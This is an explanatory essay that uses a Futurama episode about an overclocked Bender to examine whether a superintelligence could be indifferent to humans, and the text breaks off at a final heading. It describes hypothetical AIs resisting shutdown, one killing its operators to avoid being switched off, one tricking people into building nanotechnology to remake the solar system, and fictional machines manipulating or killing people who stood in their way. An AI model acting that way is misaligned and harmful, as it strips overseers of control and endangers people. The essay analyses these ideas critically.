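# Bender's Overclocked CPU and the Idea That a Superintelligence Might Ignore Humanity

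## The Futurama episode in which Bender outgrows his friends

"Overclockwise" is an episode of *Futurama*, an American animated comedy about a delivery company in the 31st century. In it, Bender, the company's robot, becomes so intelligent that he stops caring about his friends and withdraws to a cave behind Niagara Falls. Ken Keeler wrote the episode, Raymie Muzquiz directed it, and Comedy Central first showed it on 1 September 2011.

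The story is a comic version of a possibility that people who study artificial intelligence (AI) also discuss seriously. At the falls, Bender has no quarrel with humans but cannot see why their troubles should concern him. Most speculation about very intelligent machines instead has them either serving humanity or turning on it.

A mind like Bender's is usually called a *superintelligence*, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in much this way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AISafety.info's short explainer *What is "superintelligence"?* stresses the breadth of his definition. A chess program that can beat every human is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. Within the fiction, Bender becomes a superintelligence by the end of the episode, having started it as a poor player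 of one video game.

### From a video game to a waterfall

Bender plays *World of World War II 3* with his friend and colleague Fry and with Cubert, the young clone of the company's owner, Professor Farnsworth. Bender is twelve years out of date, and the team loses badly. Cubert clears terabytes of old catchphrases out of Bender's memory and overclocks him, making his processor run faster than its maker intended. The team wins the next match, but the losers are the sons of Mom, the industrialist who manufactured Bender, and the modification breaks her licence agreement. Police arrest Cubert and the Professor, and Mom sends a swarm of flying robots to fetch Bender for a reset to factory settings.

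By then Bender has started to improve himself. He finds a spare processor in his own chest compartment, reads many books and connects himself to a water cooler to avoid overheating. He can now predict events well enough to destroy the flying robots with a trap involving a badminton net and a microwaved turkey. He takes ten more processors from the wrecks. According to the dialogue in The Infosphere's *Overclockwise* (an entry in a fan-run encyclopedia of the series), these will open "the loftiest realms o' thought" to him. The review in WhatCulture's *TV Review* describes a loop from here on, in which more overclocking requires more cooling, which in turn allows more overclocking. Bender leaves the "monobrains" and goes looking for a larger water supply.

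While Bender is missing, the judge fines the defendants $10,000 for every day they fail to produce him, the company nears bankruptcy, and Leela, the woman Fry loves, leaves for a job in deep space. In despair, Fry goes over Niagara Falls in a barrel and discovers a cave behind the water. Bender has become the cave. He has hacked himself inside out, the falls cool him, the whole universe serves as his processor, and he says he has passed "the existential singularity". Fry begs him to help at the trial. Bender refuses, saying that the two defendants are guilty, the court will convict them, and none of this matters to him. Fry then asks whether he has a future with Leela. Bender looks sad, gives no answer and sends him away.

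Bender turns up in court anyway. When he accuses Mom of prosecuting a child, she drops the charges against Cubert because she fears the jury will pity him. Bender then argues that the Professor and Cubert, his clone, are legally the same person, so she can no longer try the Professor for the same offence. The case collapses, and a furious Mom captures Bender and resets him. He has kept a written prediction of Fry and Leela's life together, which they read in the closing scene.

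The script gives no clear reason for Bender's return. The A.V. Club's *Futurama* says he comes back "for reasons that even he can't understand". Other reviewers doubted that he had ever fully lost his human feelings. Pop Thruster's *Futurama, “Overclockwise”* (2024) argues that a Bender without concern for human emotion would have had no cause to send Fry away when Fry asked about Leela, or to get angry about Randy, a minor character whose name comes up in the cave. Gizmodo's *Futurama turns Bender into a god* similarly notes that Bender seems to have given up all human feeling until someone mentions Randy. A detail in the plot notes on TV Tropes also supports this view. Bender prints out answers to life's great questions, and he throws away the reason we exist but keeps the page about his friends.

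Bender's detachment is shallower than Fry believes when he tells the others that Bender no longer cares about them. This also has a practical explanation outside the story. Keeler wrote the script as a possible last episode, before Comedy Central had renewed the series, so he needed to end it with Bender back among his friends.

### Speed and heat

Cubert's trick is a real one, and hobbyists use it for the same purpose. A processor works through its steps in time with a clock, an electrical signal that in modern chips beats billions of times a second. Overclocking sets that clock above the manufacturer's rating. The price is heat. At each beat some of the chip's switches charge or discharge the tiny wires connected to them. The energy in each such event grows with the square of the supply voltage, and the number of events per second grows with the clock frequency. The formula for this switching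 (or dynamic) power, as given in MSOE's *CMOS Logic Power* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance of the wires and gates (how much charge they take up per volt), V is the voltage and f is the frequency. Voltage comes into it because a faster clock usually needs more of it: if the voltage is too low, signals do not reach the next part of the circuit before the next beat. Suppose that an overclocker raises the frequency by 20% and the voltage by 10%. The power then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1² = 1.2 × 1.21, or about 1.45. A fifth more speed costs nearly half as much heat again.

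A processor's power use rises faster than its clock frequency, a relation Greaves calls worse than linear in *Silicon Power and Technology* (2012). A table in the University of Cambridge notes on the subject gives an example circuit whose dynamic power rises from 136 to 486 milliwatts, a factor of about 3.6, when its clock doubles from 200 to 400 megahertz and its voltage rises from 1.35 to 1.8 volts. *Overclocking Core 2 Duo*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a similar effect in a real desktop processor, where a 28% faster clock at raised voltage increased peak power from 134 to 200 watts.

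Bender's need for a waterfall exaggerates a real effect. If his original processor and the eleven he adds were identical, and all ran with the modest overclock worked out above, together they would give off about 17 times the dynamic heat that the original chip did before overclocking (12 × 1.45). That might well be more heat than an office water cooler could remove.

The episode leaves out how little speed overclocking can add. The current record for a commercial processor is 9,206 megahertz, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*. The overclocker needed liquid helium, a hand-picked chip and a team of helpers. Only one core had to reach that speed, and the result beat the previous record by less than 1%. In the Intel white paper *Server and Workstation Overclocking Risks*, Ramakrishnan warned business customers that overclocking voids the warranty and can permanently damage the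 processor. It can also cause undetected errors, so the machine keeps working with wrong data. An overclocked chip still runs the same program, so at best it gets the same answers sooner.

### A faster mind and a better one

Bostrom's book defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. His example, which the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* reproduce, is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a thousand years contain about 8.8 million hours and a millionth of that is a little under nine hours. Cubert's kind of overclocking gives a far smaller speedup. With a clock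 20% faster, a job that took five days takes just over four.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. The chapter summary *Superintelligence 5* describes it as able to carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom's third category is *collective superintelligence*, in which many smaller intellects work together. Such a collective does best on jobs that can be split into parts. Bender's extra processors somewhat resemble one, though they end up as a single mind.

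The line between speed and quality is less sharp than it looks. Bostrom observes that a human with enough time could work through any computation by hand. On that view, a quality superintelligence would differ from a patient clerk only in speed. But the clerk can only follow a procedure that someone has already found, and finding it is the part we normally call intelligence.

Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objects to the whole idea of superintelligent AI on the grounds that speed is not intelligence. He says many people who worry about superintelligence have "a speed fetish", and argues that speed helps only once there is a function to compute. Chess roughly illustrates his point. A program that examines every possible sequence of moves, with about 30 options at each turn, must become 30 times faster to look one move further ahead, so a thousandfold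 gain in speed lets it look only about two moves further. A better way of judging positions, which a faster clock cannot supply, may help far more.

This seems to me exactly right as a criticism of the episode. Cubert speeds up a robot who is bad at video games, and the robot becomes able to foresee the future and win a lawsuit, though nothing in the hardware explains the change. But Bringsjord also holds that superintelligent AI is probably mathematically impossible, at least if it is based on the mathematics that AI uses now, and the remark about speed does not establish that. It shows that a fast clock is not enough, but leaves open whether people or machines will find the functions that are worth running fast.

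### What Bender wants, and what he takes

Intelligence, of either sort, is how well an agent gets what it wants. What it wants is a separate question. An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only because it helps to reach a final goal.

Bender wants the waterfall to cool his processors, and he wants the processors so that he can think loftier thoughts. If he had a chip that gave off no heat, he would have no use for Niagara. He seems to want the loftier thoughts for their own sake, as a final goal, since he never says what they are for, but a few minutes of cartoon is too little evidence to be sure. His friendship with Fry used to be a final goal too, or close to one. If he had valued Fry only as a partner for video games, Fry would have become useless to him when he lost interest in games, and the scene in the cave would not be sad. In Keeler's script, a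 great gain in intelligence wears such attachments away. This is a substantial assumption about minds, and it may well be false.

Even at his most remote, Bender still needs physical resources. He pulls ten processors out of robots that belong to somebody else. He then settles into a hydroelectric plant and, according to The Infosphere's *Niagara Falls Hydroelectric Plant*, becomes part of it. He bears no ill will toward the people who relied on its electricity, but he occupies their power station without considering them in his plans. Nobody in the episode asks what happens to them.

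For the most part, though, he does no damage. Paste's critic even complained in *Futurama* (2011) that Bender becomes a god and the universe stays exactly as it was. That is a fair description, and the universe stays the same because Bender wants only one waterfall. Keeler could easily have written him to want more.

### Two claims

A comedy can illustrate an idea about superintelligence, but its story isn't evidence for or against what real machines would do. Bender withdraws because the plot requires his absence, spares everyone because the series is a comedy, and comes home because the episode might have been the last. The story is useful because it conflates two claims that many people also conflate in serious discussion.

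The first claim is that a superintelligence could be indifferent to humans without being hostile to them. Roughly, its ultimate goals would not include either helping or harming humans. In the cave, Fry thinks Bender has become indifferent in this way, but Bender looks sad and later turns up in court, which does not fit that description.

The second claim is that such a superintelligence would therefore leave humans alone, meaning that it would act so that they kept their lives and the conditions they need. This is a claim about conduct, and inferring it from the first claim requires considerable support, because an agent's final goals don't directly show what it will acquire while pursuing them. Someone could fully accept the first claim and still reject the second because of the power station alone.

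## What it means for an AI to be indifferent and not hostile

An agent's attitude to humans lies in how it ranks outcomes. Let h stand for how well humans fare in an outcome, and let x stand for everything else about it, from the output of a factory to the state of distant galaxies. A function U(x, h) gives each outcome a score, and the agent prefers higher scores. The score reflects final goals only, not instrumental ones. Now hold x fixed and change h alone:

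- If U never changes, the agent is *indifferent* to humans.
- If U rises as h falls, the agent is *hostile*.
- If U rises with h, the agent is *caring*.

Real attitudes don't always fit the three categories of caring, indifferent and hostile. No single number can describe how billions of people fare, and an agent that wants its makers to prosper and their rivals to suffer fits none of the three. An agent that gives human welfare a tiny weight counts as caring, even if the weight is too small to affect most of its choices.

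The condition about holding x fixed matters because in practice x and h move together. People dig mines, grow food and switch machines off, so an agent with no concern for them may still need to watch them closely. Suppose an AI runs a copper mine, and its score U is the number of tonnes of copper it ends up with each week. Human miners do the digging, and output is 100h tonnes, where h runs from 0 (the miners are dead) to 1 (they are thriving). A clinic that raises h from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 20 tonnes a week. If the clinic uses resources worth 5 tonnes, the AI gains 15 tonnes overall, so it builds the clinic. Later the AI buys digging machines. Its goal is unchanged, but the clinic now adds no copper and still uses resources worth 5 tonnes, so the AI closes it.

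If a single number can stand for x, calculus separates the two influences:

dU/dh = ∂U/∂h + (∂U/∂x) × (dx/dh)

The first term on the right is the agent's attitude, and the second is the effect that human welfare has on everything else the agent wants. For the mining AI, the first term is always zero. The second is 100 when people dig and zero once machines do, and it would be negative for people whose village stood on top of the ore. Someone who observes only the AI's conduct sees the sum of the two terms, so they cannot tell from a well-run clinic whether the AI cares about miners.

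### What people mistake for indifference

An indifferent agent may be well informed about humans, unlike one that has failed to notice them. Bender, in his cave, knows how the trial will end and still sees no reason to attend. The two kinds of agent respond differently to new information. A driver who cares about children but has not seen the one in the road brakes as soon as a passenger shouts, while an indifferent driver brakes only to avoid damaging the car or going to prison.

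Contempt is different from indifference. In a draft chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, discusses Agent Smith, the artificial villain of the film *The Matrix*. Smith at first seems cool and unemotional, but while interrogating a human prisoner he vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows it as a human face would. Someone that disgusted by people would usually give something up to be rid of them, which makes him hostile under the definition above.

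Yudkowsky explains such characters by arguing that humans evolved to predict other humans, so they imagine human feelings in minds that may have none. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about God. The listeners said they believed God can be in many places at once, yet they retold the stories as if he could be in only one. A second group heard the same stories about an all-seeing computer called Uncomp and also pictured it in strongly human terms, though less so than the first group pictured God. The experiment concerned place and attention rather than motives, so it supports Yudkowsky's explanation only indirectly.

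An agent can treat people as tools whether it is indifferent, hostile or kind. The indifferent mining AI uses its miners as tools while they dig, a sadistic slave owner does the same with his slaves, and a kind employer also wants the work done. An indifferent agent that has no use for people does not treat them as tools.

Respect can look like indifference from a distance. One government may forbid anyone to land on an island whose inhabitants want no visitors, while another has never bothered to send a ship. The islanders see an empty sea in both cases. If prospectors find oil under the island, only the first government has a reason to leave it there. Respect also need not appear in U. An agent may rank outcomes without regard for h and still obey a rule against killing people, because the rule limits what the agent will do to get what it wants.

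Indifference to humanity can be confused with the technical term "utility indifference". Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to make an AI not care whether a particular event happens, such as its own destruction by explosives. If the AI expects a score of 10 if the explosives don't go off and 2 if they do, its designer adds 8 to every outcome in which they go off, so the AI no longer gains by seizing the detonator. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined this approach for shutdown buttons and found that no proposal yet met all their requirements. Such an AI would not care whether humans switched it off or altered it, but it could still be hostile to them or care about them deeply.

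### Attitude and conduct

A caring agent can do terrible harm. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose programmers tell it to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off. Loving parents make mistakes of the same kind, so the AI can still count as caring even if it cares about a feeling and not about how people really fare. A hostile agent may do no damage for as long as it would lose too much by attacking.

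The table gives an example of each combination. An AI that spares people counts as leaving them alone whatever its reason.

| Attitude | Harms humans | Leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | An AI that wants a population dead releases a poison | An AI that wants a population dead holds back because the survivors could destroy it |
| Indifferent | An AI that wants electricity dams a river and drowns a town | An AI that wants copper keeps its miners healthy because they dig it |
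| Caring | An AI that wants people to feel satisfied drugs them all | An AI that wants people to flourish lets them run their own affairs |

In the right-hand column, both the hostile AI and the indifferent one spare people for reasons that can stop applying. The survivors may lose their weapons, and machines may replace the miners.

### Ants, bees and chess

The physicist Stephen Hawking illustrated harm without malice in a 2015 Reddit Q&A. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. A teacher of AI had written that software has no evil morality and merely optimises a function that humans wrote. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the issue, and replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He wrote that you probably don't hate ants, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad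 for the ants".

Hawking's story gives the engineer only one valley to flood, so the ants drown whether the engineer is indifferent to them or cares about them slightly. If there were two valleys that would give the same power at the same cost, and only one had an anthill, an ant-hater would flood that one, and an indifferent engineer would choose at random. Many people would probably choose the valley without ants. An engineer who did that would care about ants a little, though perhaps not enough to give up a single kilowatt for them.

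A builder who finds a beehive in a wall is harder to classify. Bees sting, so he can't overlook them as the engineer overlooks the ants. He puts on a protective suit and kills them with a spray, which a bystander might well call hostile. But suppose the bees had left the night before. A builder who only wants the wall would be pleased to save the price of the spray, while one who hated bees would be disappointed that they escaped. The first builder is indifferent to bees under the definition, even though he would have killed them all on purpose.

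A chess program counts as indifferent under the definition, even though it has no notion that humans exist. Its score for a position depends only on the pieces, so no change in human welfare can alter it. Calling the program indifferent seems acceptable because the definition requires only a ranking in which human welfare does not appear, not a feeling of boredom or detachment. The program is harmless because all it can do is choose moves.

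The chess program, however, scores a position higher when its opponent stands worse, so it would be hostile if h included success at chess. It makes sense to put the result of the game in x and the opponent's life and health in h. That works for chess, but an AI that wanted to own more farmland than humanity does would score higher as people lost the land that feeds them. In such a case, it is hard to separate the result of the contest from human welfare.

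### Yudkowsky's sentence

Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), contains what has become the standard short statement of the idea. "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you," he wrote, but you are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". People still often quote the wording from his earlier draft, "does not hate you, nor does it love you".

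The sentence comes near the end of a long hypothetical. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human and learns to design proteins. It emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, then pays somebody to mix the delivered vials, or tricks them into it. The resulting proteins form a crude machine that builds better machines, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things from individual molecules and atoms. He guesses this might take a week. The AI could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill humans unless its choices depended partly on the effects on living things and people.

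In this setting, the first half of the sentence describes an AI whose ranking leaves out h. The second half depends on the enormous power that Yudkowsky has just granted the AI for the sake of argument. He called the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and opened the discussion by warning that added detail makes a story less probable even when it makes the story more convincing. Whether an indifferent AI with less power would do comparable harm requires a separate argument.

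### Is indifference morally better?

At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky calls nature indifferent rather than cruel, and adds that its neutrality "often seems indistinguishable from outright hostility". This may be true for the victims, but many moral traditions judge a harm partly by whether the agent intended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Philosophers trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he does not intend the death.

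An indifferent agent can intend harm rather than merely foresee it. Hawking's ants die as a side effect of the reservoir, but the builder kills the bees in the beehive because he needs them gone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal definition of intention for AI systems, under which an agent intends an intermediate outcome if it helps the agent reach its goal. By this definition, an indifferent AI that killed its operators to stop them switching it off would intend their deaths, even though it did not want the deaths for their own sake.

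Even where the harm is only a side effect, the principle does little to excuse an indifferent AI, because it covers only harm done in pursuit of a good end, and a large pile of copper isn't obviously a good end. The law can be stricter. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, a 2021 paper, describes "oblique intent", a term from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Under this concept, a side effect counts as intended if it was extremely likely, whether or not the agent desired it. A superintelligence would foresee far more of the consequences of its actions than a person can, so it could seldom claim that it didn't expect the damage.

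Yudkowsky's example of an AI that uses people's atoms raises a subtler difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. A defender of the AI could argue that it intends only to use the atoms, and that the person's death is a side effect. This excuse is absurd, but it is hard to say why, because the AI has no use for the death itself. The philosopher Warren Quinn replaced intention with what he called direct agency, which does not require the harm itself to be useful, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes him. Roughly, it is enough that the agent deliberately involves the victims to get what it wants. On Quinn's view, an AI that takes people apart for materials does something worse than one that drowns them by flooding the land behind a dam.

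People do not seem to excuse indifference much either. In a well-known experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will harm the environment and replies that he doesn't care about that and only wants profit. Most said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, most said that he had not helped it intentionally.

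A comparison of consequences gives indifference a clearer advantage. Take two AIs with the same options and the same other goals, and again let one number stand for x. The indifferent AI picks option a, which has the highest x. The hostile AI picks option b, which has the highest value of x − kh, where k is a positive number that measures its hostility. Because a has the highest x,

x_a ≥ x_b

and because the hostile AI ranks b at least as high as a,

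x_b − k × h_b ≥ x_a − k × h_a

The second line rearranges to k × (h_a − h_b) ≥ x_a − x_b. The right-hand side is never negative, so h_a is at least as large as h_b, and people never fare worse under the indifferent AI than under the hostile one. A hostile AI would give up some of x to hurt people, and might even keep them alive to do so.

However, the proof allows for a tie. If the option with the highest x already kills everyone, and the hostile AI wants nothing worse than that, the two AIs do the same thing. An indifferent AI also isn't necessarily safer than a hostile one with different goals or powers. For example, an indifferent AI that can use the whole solar system is far more dangerous than a hostile one that cannot get out of a laptop.

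## Machines that lose interest in people in other fiction

Popular fiction has plenty of hostile machines. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Skynet, the military network in the film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off, then hunts the survivors. An indifferent machine might do the same if it expected people to try again to switch it off.

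In a smaller group of stories, a mind outgrows people and turns away from them, as Bender does. The writers had to decide what such a mind would want, what it would take from the human world, and what it would do to anyone in its way. The four cases below differ on these questions, and most of the minds in them are not indifferent in the strict sense defined earlier.

### Golem XIV and Honest Annie

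In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem presents "Golem XIV" as a book from the 21st century. It consists of two lectures by a supercomputer, with a foreword and an afterword by scientists who worked with the machine. In *Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster from Massachusetts"), the critic Stanisław Bereś (2015) dates the first version to 1973 and the complete one to 1981, and reports that Lem considered it one of his most important works.

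In the story, the United States spends $276 billion on computers to command its armed forces, but they keep losing interest in war. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence, and is dismantled. Golem XIV tells the military staff that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or America's position in the world, and still refuses when they threaten to dismantle it too. Honest Annie, whose nickname is short for "annihilator", is a more powerful machine of a different design. After nine months of education, she stops responding to anyone. The Pentagon eventually lends both machines to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Golem XIV lectures and Annie stays silent.

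Golem wants knowledge. It has no body to look after and no feelings to satisfy, so it thinks it can only be a philosopher, and it wants to find out what its existence is and where it leads. In return for its lectures, it takes a building and power, and it admits that it lives "on your electricity account". Annie doesn't need even that. According to Golem, she releases nuclear energy by thinking in the right way and uses all of it, so no radiation escapes. Golem adds that she could do the same at a great distance and on a large scale.

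Irving Creve, the scientist who writes the foreword, says that Golem has no interest in power and adds in parentheses that humanity is therefore in no danger of such machines taking over. His colleague Richard Popp's afterword, written twenty years later, contains a good reason to doubt that inference.

### The plotters and the flies

A secret group called the Hussites, short for Humanity Salvation Squad, decides to destroy both machines by sending a truck full of dynamite into the underground car park. On the first attempt the truck's brakes jam. On another, the radio transmitter meant to steer the truck breaks down. Then the two people leading the operation come down with meningitis. The next day an exploding gas tank burns the team that replaces them. Finally the dynamite goes off while the conspirators are loading it in a repair shop seventy miles from the institute, killing four of them.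 The accidents happen further and further from the machines. The Hussites spend almost a year building an atomic bomb, hoping to blackmail the government into destroying the machines, but Golem and Annie fall silent for good before the group can use it.

Popp believes that Annie caused the accidents. He compares her to a man at his desk who chases flies away and swats the ones that keep coming back without asking what they want. He writes that she "kept out of their affairs, so long as they did not disturb her." He doesn't know what she would have done if the blackmail had worked and the government had attacked her, but he thinks it might have ended in catastrophe.

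He admits that his evidence is circumstantial. Bereś likewise stresses that nobody in the story can prove a machine caused the accidents, let alone which one. Yet Bereś also writes that the machines crushed the group, and elsewhere in the same essay that their revolt harms nobody and at most costs the government a few hundred billion dollars. The claim that it harms nobody is hard to reconcile with four deaths, but the mistake is easy to make because neither machine wants anything the dead men had.

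If Popp is right about her, Annie comes close to strict indifference. She seems to have had no quarrel with the Hussites until they threatened her, and she would probably have forgotten them if they had given up when the brakes jammed, much as a builder with no feelings about bees is glad to find the hive empty. Her restraint doesn't fit this reading well, because a mind that gave human lives no weight could have killed the conspirators at the start and avoided further interruptions. Perhaps she preferred the smallest intervention that might work, or perhaps she gave their lives a very small weight.

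Either way, her lack of interest protected people only while they kept out of her way. Annie herself judged whether they had, and she would not have explained her judgement to anyone. A mind that takes nothing from people and does nothing to provoke them may also frighten them into attacking it. Popp recalls that Golem aroused fear and hatred more by its presence than by anything it said, and a silent machine with Annie's powers is unlikely to have been more reassuring.

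Golem is harder to classify. Creve thinks it takes great interest in humans as a species, though little in individuals, but that interest doesn't necessarily mean it cares what happens to them. Golem denies that its politeness hides scorn or complete indifference. It tells its audience that it wants to help mankind, but argues that it can't do so by force. If it disabled every nuclear weapon, people would go back to older weapons, and if it banned those, they would invent genetic ones. Eventually it would have to close the laboratories and police the whole planet.

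Popp adds that Golem thought violence senseless rather than immoral, like using force on a geometry problem. He also reads the last lecture as an assurance that people will not share the fate of the flies, since both machines have already decided to leave. If he is right about that too, Golem gives human welfare some weight, and the other machine, which never speaks, is the better example of indifference.

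The two machines depart at ten past two one morning. Both draw unusual amounts of power for nine minutes and then stop. Nobody ever learns whether they rose to a higher form of existence or died trying. Golem has already explained why a growing mind cannot stay on Earth. It describes intelligence as rising through a series of zones and estimates that a brain in the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, while one in the eighteenth would turn the continents to lava. Bender has the same problem on a smaller scale and uses a waterfall for cooling.

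This explains why the largest minds would have to leave Earth, but not why they would leave early. A mind in the twelfth zone could stay if it took an ocean, and Golem doesn't say what would stop it.

### *Neuromancer*

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) has two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, which belong to a rich family living in orbit. The law forbids AIs to grow beyond a fixed limit, and the Turing police enforce it. A member of the family has built into Wintermute a compulsion to merge with Neuromancer, and Wintermute can neither resist nor fully explain this compulsion.

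Wintermute needs people in order to merge, because someone has to break into the family's home and speak a password. It arranges for a ruined hacker called Case to be cured of nerve damage, and its front man has sacs of poison planted in Case's arteries so that he will finish the job on time. The front man is a traumatised soldier whom Wintermute has given a false personality. When that personality collapses, Wintermute ejects him into space. It also takes control of nearby machines to kill three Turing officers who have arrested Case. None of this seems to involve malice. Wintermute looks after the people it needs and disposes of others, for the same kind of reason that the copper-mining AI opens and closes its clinic.

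After the merger, the new mind appears on a screen in Case's hotel room and tells him that it has become the matrix, the network that joins the world's computers. When he asks whether it runs the world now, it answers that nothing has changed and that it talks to its own kind. It has found another such mind in signals that reached Earth from the Alpha Centauri system in the 1970s. Case, who has been paid, goes back to work.

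Nothing in the novel suggests that the merged mind is kinder than Wintermute was, even though it seems harmless at the end. Wintermute killed people who stood in the way of its unfinished task. The merged mind has what Wintermute wanted, and nobody is trying to split it in two. Wintermute's murders and the merged mind's lack of interest in Case are both consistent with indifference to people.

The AI in *Neuromancer* stays in the computers that people built and keep running, although the novelist Tracy Atkins (2012), in *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You*, mentions the book as a story about an AI that wants to leave home. The AI turns its attention away from people, but it depends on the human world at least as much as Golem does. Its lack of interest is also temporary. In Gibson's sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), minds in the network present themselves as Vodou gods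 and make bargains with people.

### *Her*

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) comes closest to a friendly departure. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's personal letters for a living, buys an operating system that talks, learns and names itself Samantha. She sorts his email, sends his best letters to a publisher and falls in love with him. At first she wants to be useful and understand her feelings, but later she wants most of all to keep growing. She takes little from Theodore beyond his time and attention.

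The operating systems then design an upgrade that lets them think without relying on matter. Theodore discovers that Samantha is talking to 8,316 others while she talks to him, and that she is in love with 641 of them. Soon after, she tells him that all the operating systems are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost endless. She says she loves him, and asks him to come and find her if he ever gets to where she is going.

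If Samantha means what she says, she cares about Theodore under the strict definition, because how he fares matters to her for its own sake, however small a part of her mind he occupies. Nothing in the film suggests that she is lying, although software sold as a companion might profess love whatever its goals were. *Her* therefore separates leaving people from ceasing to care about them, which usually go together in these plots.

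Samantha's departure is puzzling because someone who can hold thousands of conversations at once could presumably spare a tiny part of herself for a phone call each evening. An agent that cares about a person and can stay in touch with almost no effort has a reason to do so. Perhaps staying in touch is harder than it looks, or perhaps she thinks people will do better without her. The last scenes offer some support for the second explanation, because Theodore finally writes an honest letter to his former wife and then sits on a roof with a friend. Nobody tries to stop the operating systems from leaving, so we never learn how they would treat someone who did.

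### Dr. Manhattan

*Watchmen* (1986–87), a comic by the writer Alan Moore and the artist Dave Gibbons, follows the same pattern with a man instead of a machine. The physicist Jon Osterman disintegrates in a laboratory accident in 1959 and puts himself back together with almost complete control over matter. As Dr. Manhattan, he doesn't need food or air, and he experiences his past and future at once. He works for the American government and wins the Vietnam War for it, but he is mainly interested in physics.

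One scene in Vietnam is a good test of Manhattan's attitude to people. He watches a colleague, the Comedian, shoot a pregnant woman. When Manhattan protests, the Comedian replies that Manhattan could have turned the gun into steam or the bullets into mercury, but did nothing. Saving her would have taken no effort, so even slight concern for her life should have been enough to make him act. Manhattan might answer that he had no choice, since he believes that the future is fixed and that he is only acting out what he can already see. It is hard to judge an agent with this belief by its choices.

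Leaving Earth takes him no effort either. A rival, Adrian Veidt, secretly gives cancer to people who have been close to Manhattan and lets the press conclude that Manhattan caused it. Manhattan then leaves for Mars. His presence had deterred the Soviet Union, whose army now invades Afghanistan almost immediately, and the superpowers approach nuclear war. If people come to depend on a powerful mind, it can endanger them just by leaving.

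His former partner Laurie brings him back by accident. When he sees how unlikely her parents were to have a child together, he decides that any human life is a kind of miracle. This is an odd basis for concern, because improbability is a reason to be glad that a person exists but has no bearing on whether the person is happy or in pain.

Manhattan returns too late to stop Veidt from killing millions of people in New York with a fake alien attack, which frightens the superpowers into making peace. Veidt also tries to destroy Manhattan, who reassembles himself and leaves Veidt unharmed. But Manhattan kills Rorschach, a vigilante who insists on telling the world the truth, to protect the peace. He then leaves for another galaxy, where he thinks he might create some human life.

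### What the plots take for granted

The peaceful parts of these stories depend on how easily the characters can leave. Manhattan can cross space at will, Samantha no longer needs matter, and Golem and Annie are gone in nine minutes. None of them has to mine metal, build a rocket or deal with the owners of a launch site.

In most of these stories, the machine also needs nothing that humans need. Annie produces her own energy, and Manhattan can make whatever he wants. Wintermute, however, needs human hands and a human voice, and it manipulates and threatens people to get them. A mind that made no use of people but needed their land or water would not have to manipulate anyone, but it could do more damage. Only Golem's remark about the ocean touches on that possibility.

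Several of the stories also depend on the idea that greater intelligence by itself brings detachment. In Lem's story, a professor testifies that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. Another professor claims that a sufficiently advanced computer will cross a threshold and become able to question every value its makers gave it. Bender's script relies on much the same idea. But the idea isn't necessary in *Neuromancer*, because a designer gave Wintermute its purpose, and in *Her*, Samantha seems to love more people as her mind grows.

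While writing Golem's lecture, Lem concluded that a brain can be separated from a personality, and he did not share Golem's view that human emotions are redundant. If intellect and character can be separated in this way, a great intellect could be cold, but it could also have some other character.

Writers also have a practical reason to send such a mind away, because no author can write the thoughts of someone far cleverer than himself. Bereś quotes Lem comparing himself to a forger who tries to make convincing banknotes but doesn't believe they are real, and Lem admitted that he had faked the certainty with which Golem speaks. A machine that falls silent or leaves is much easier to write, since the audience never sees what it goes on to think. A writer who wants to set a later story among human beings also needs some of them to survive.

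In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Dejan Grba (2025) argues that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because it is above all drama for a popular audience. People usually raise this objection against Skynet, but it applies equally to a machine that leaves without hurting anyone.

### Being ignored and human pride

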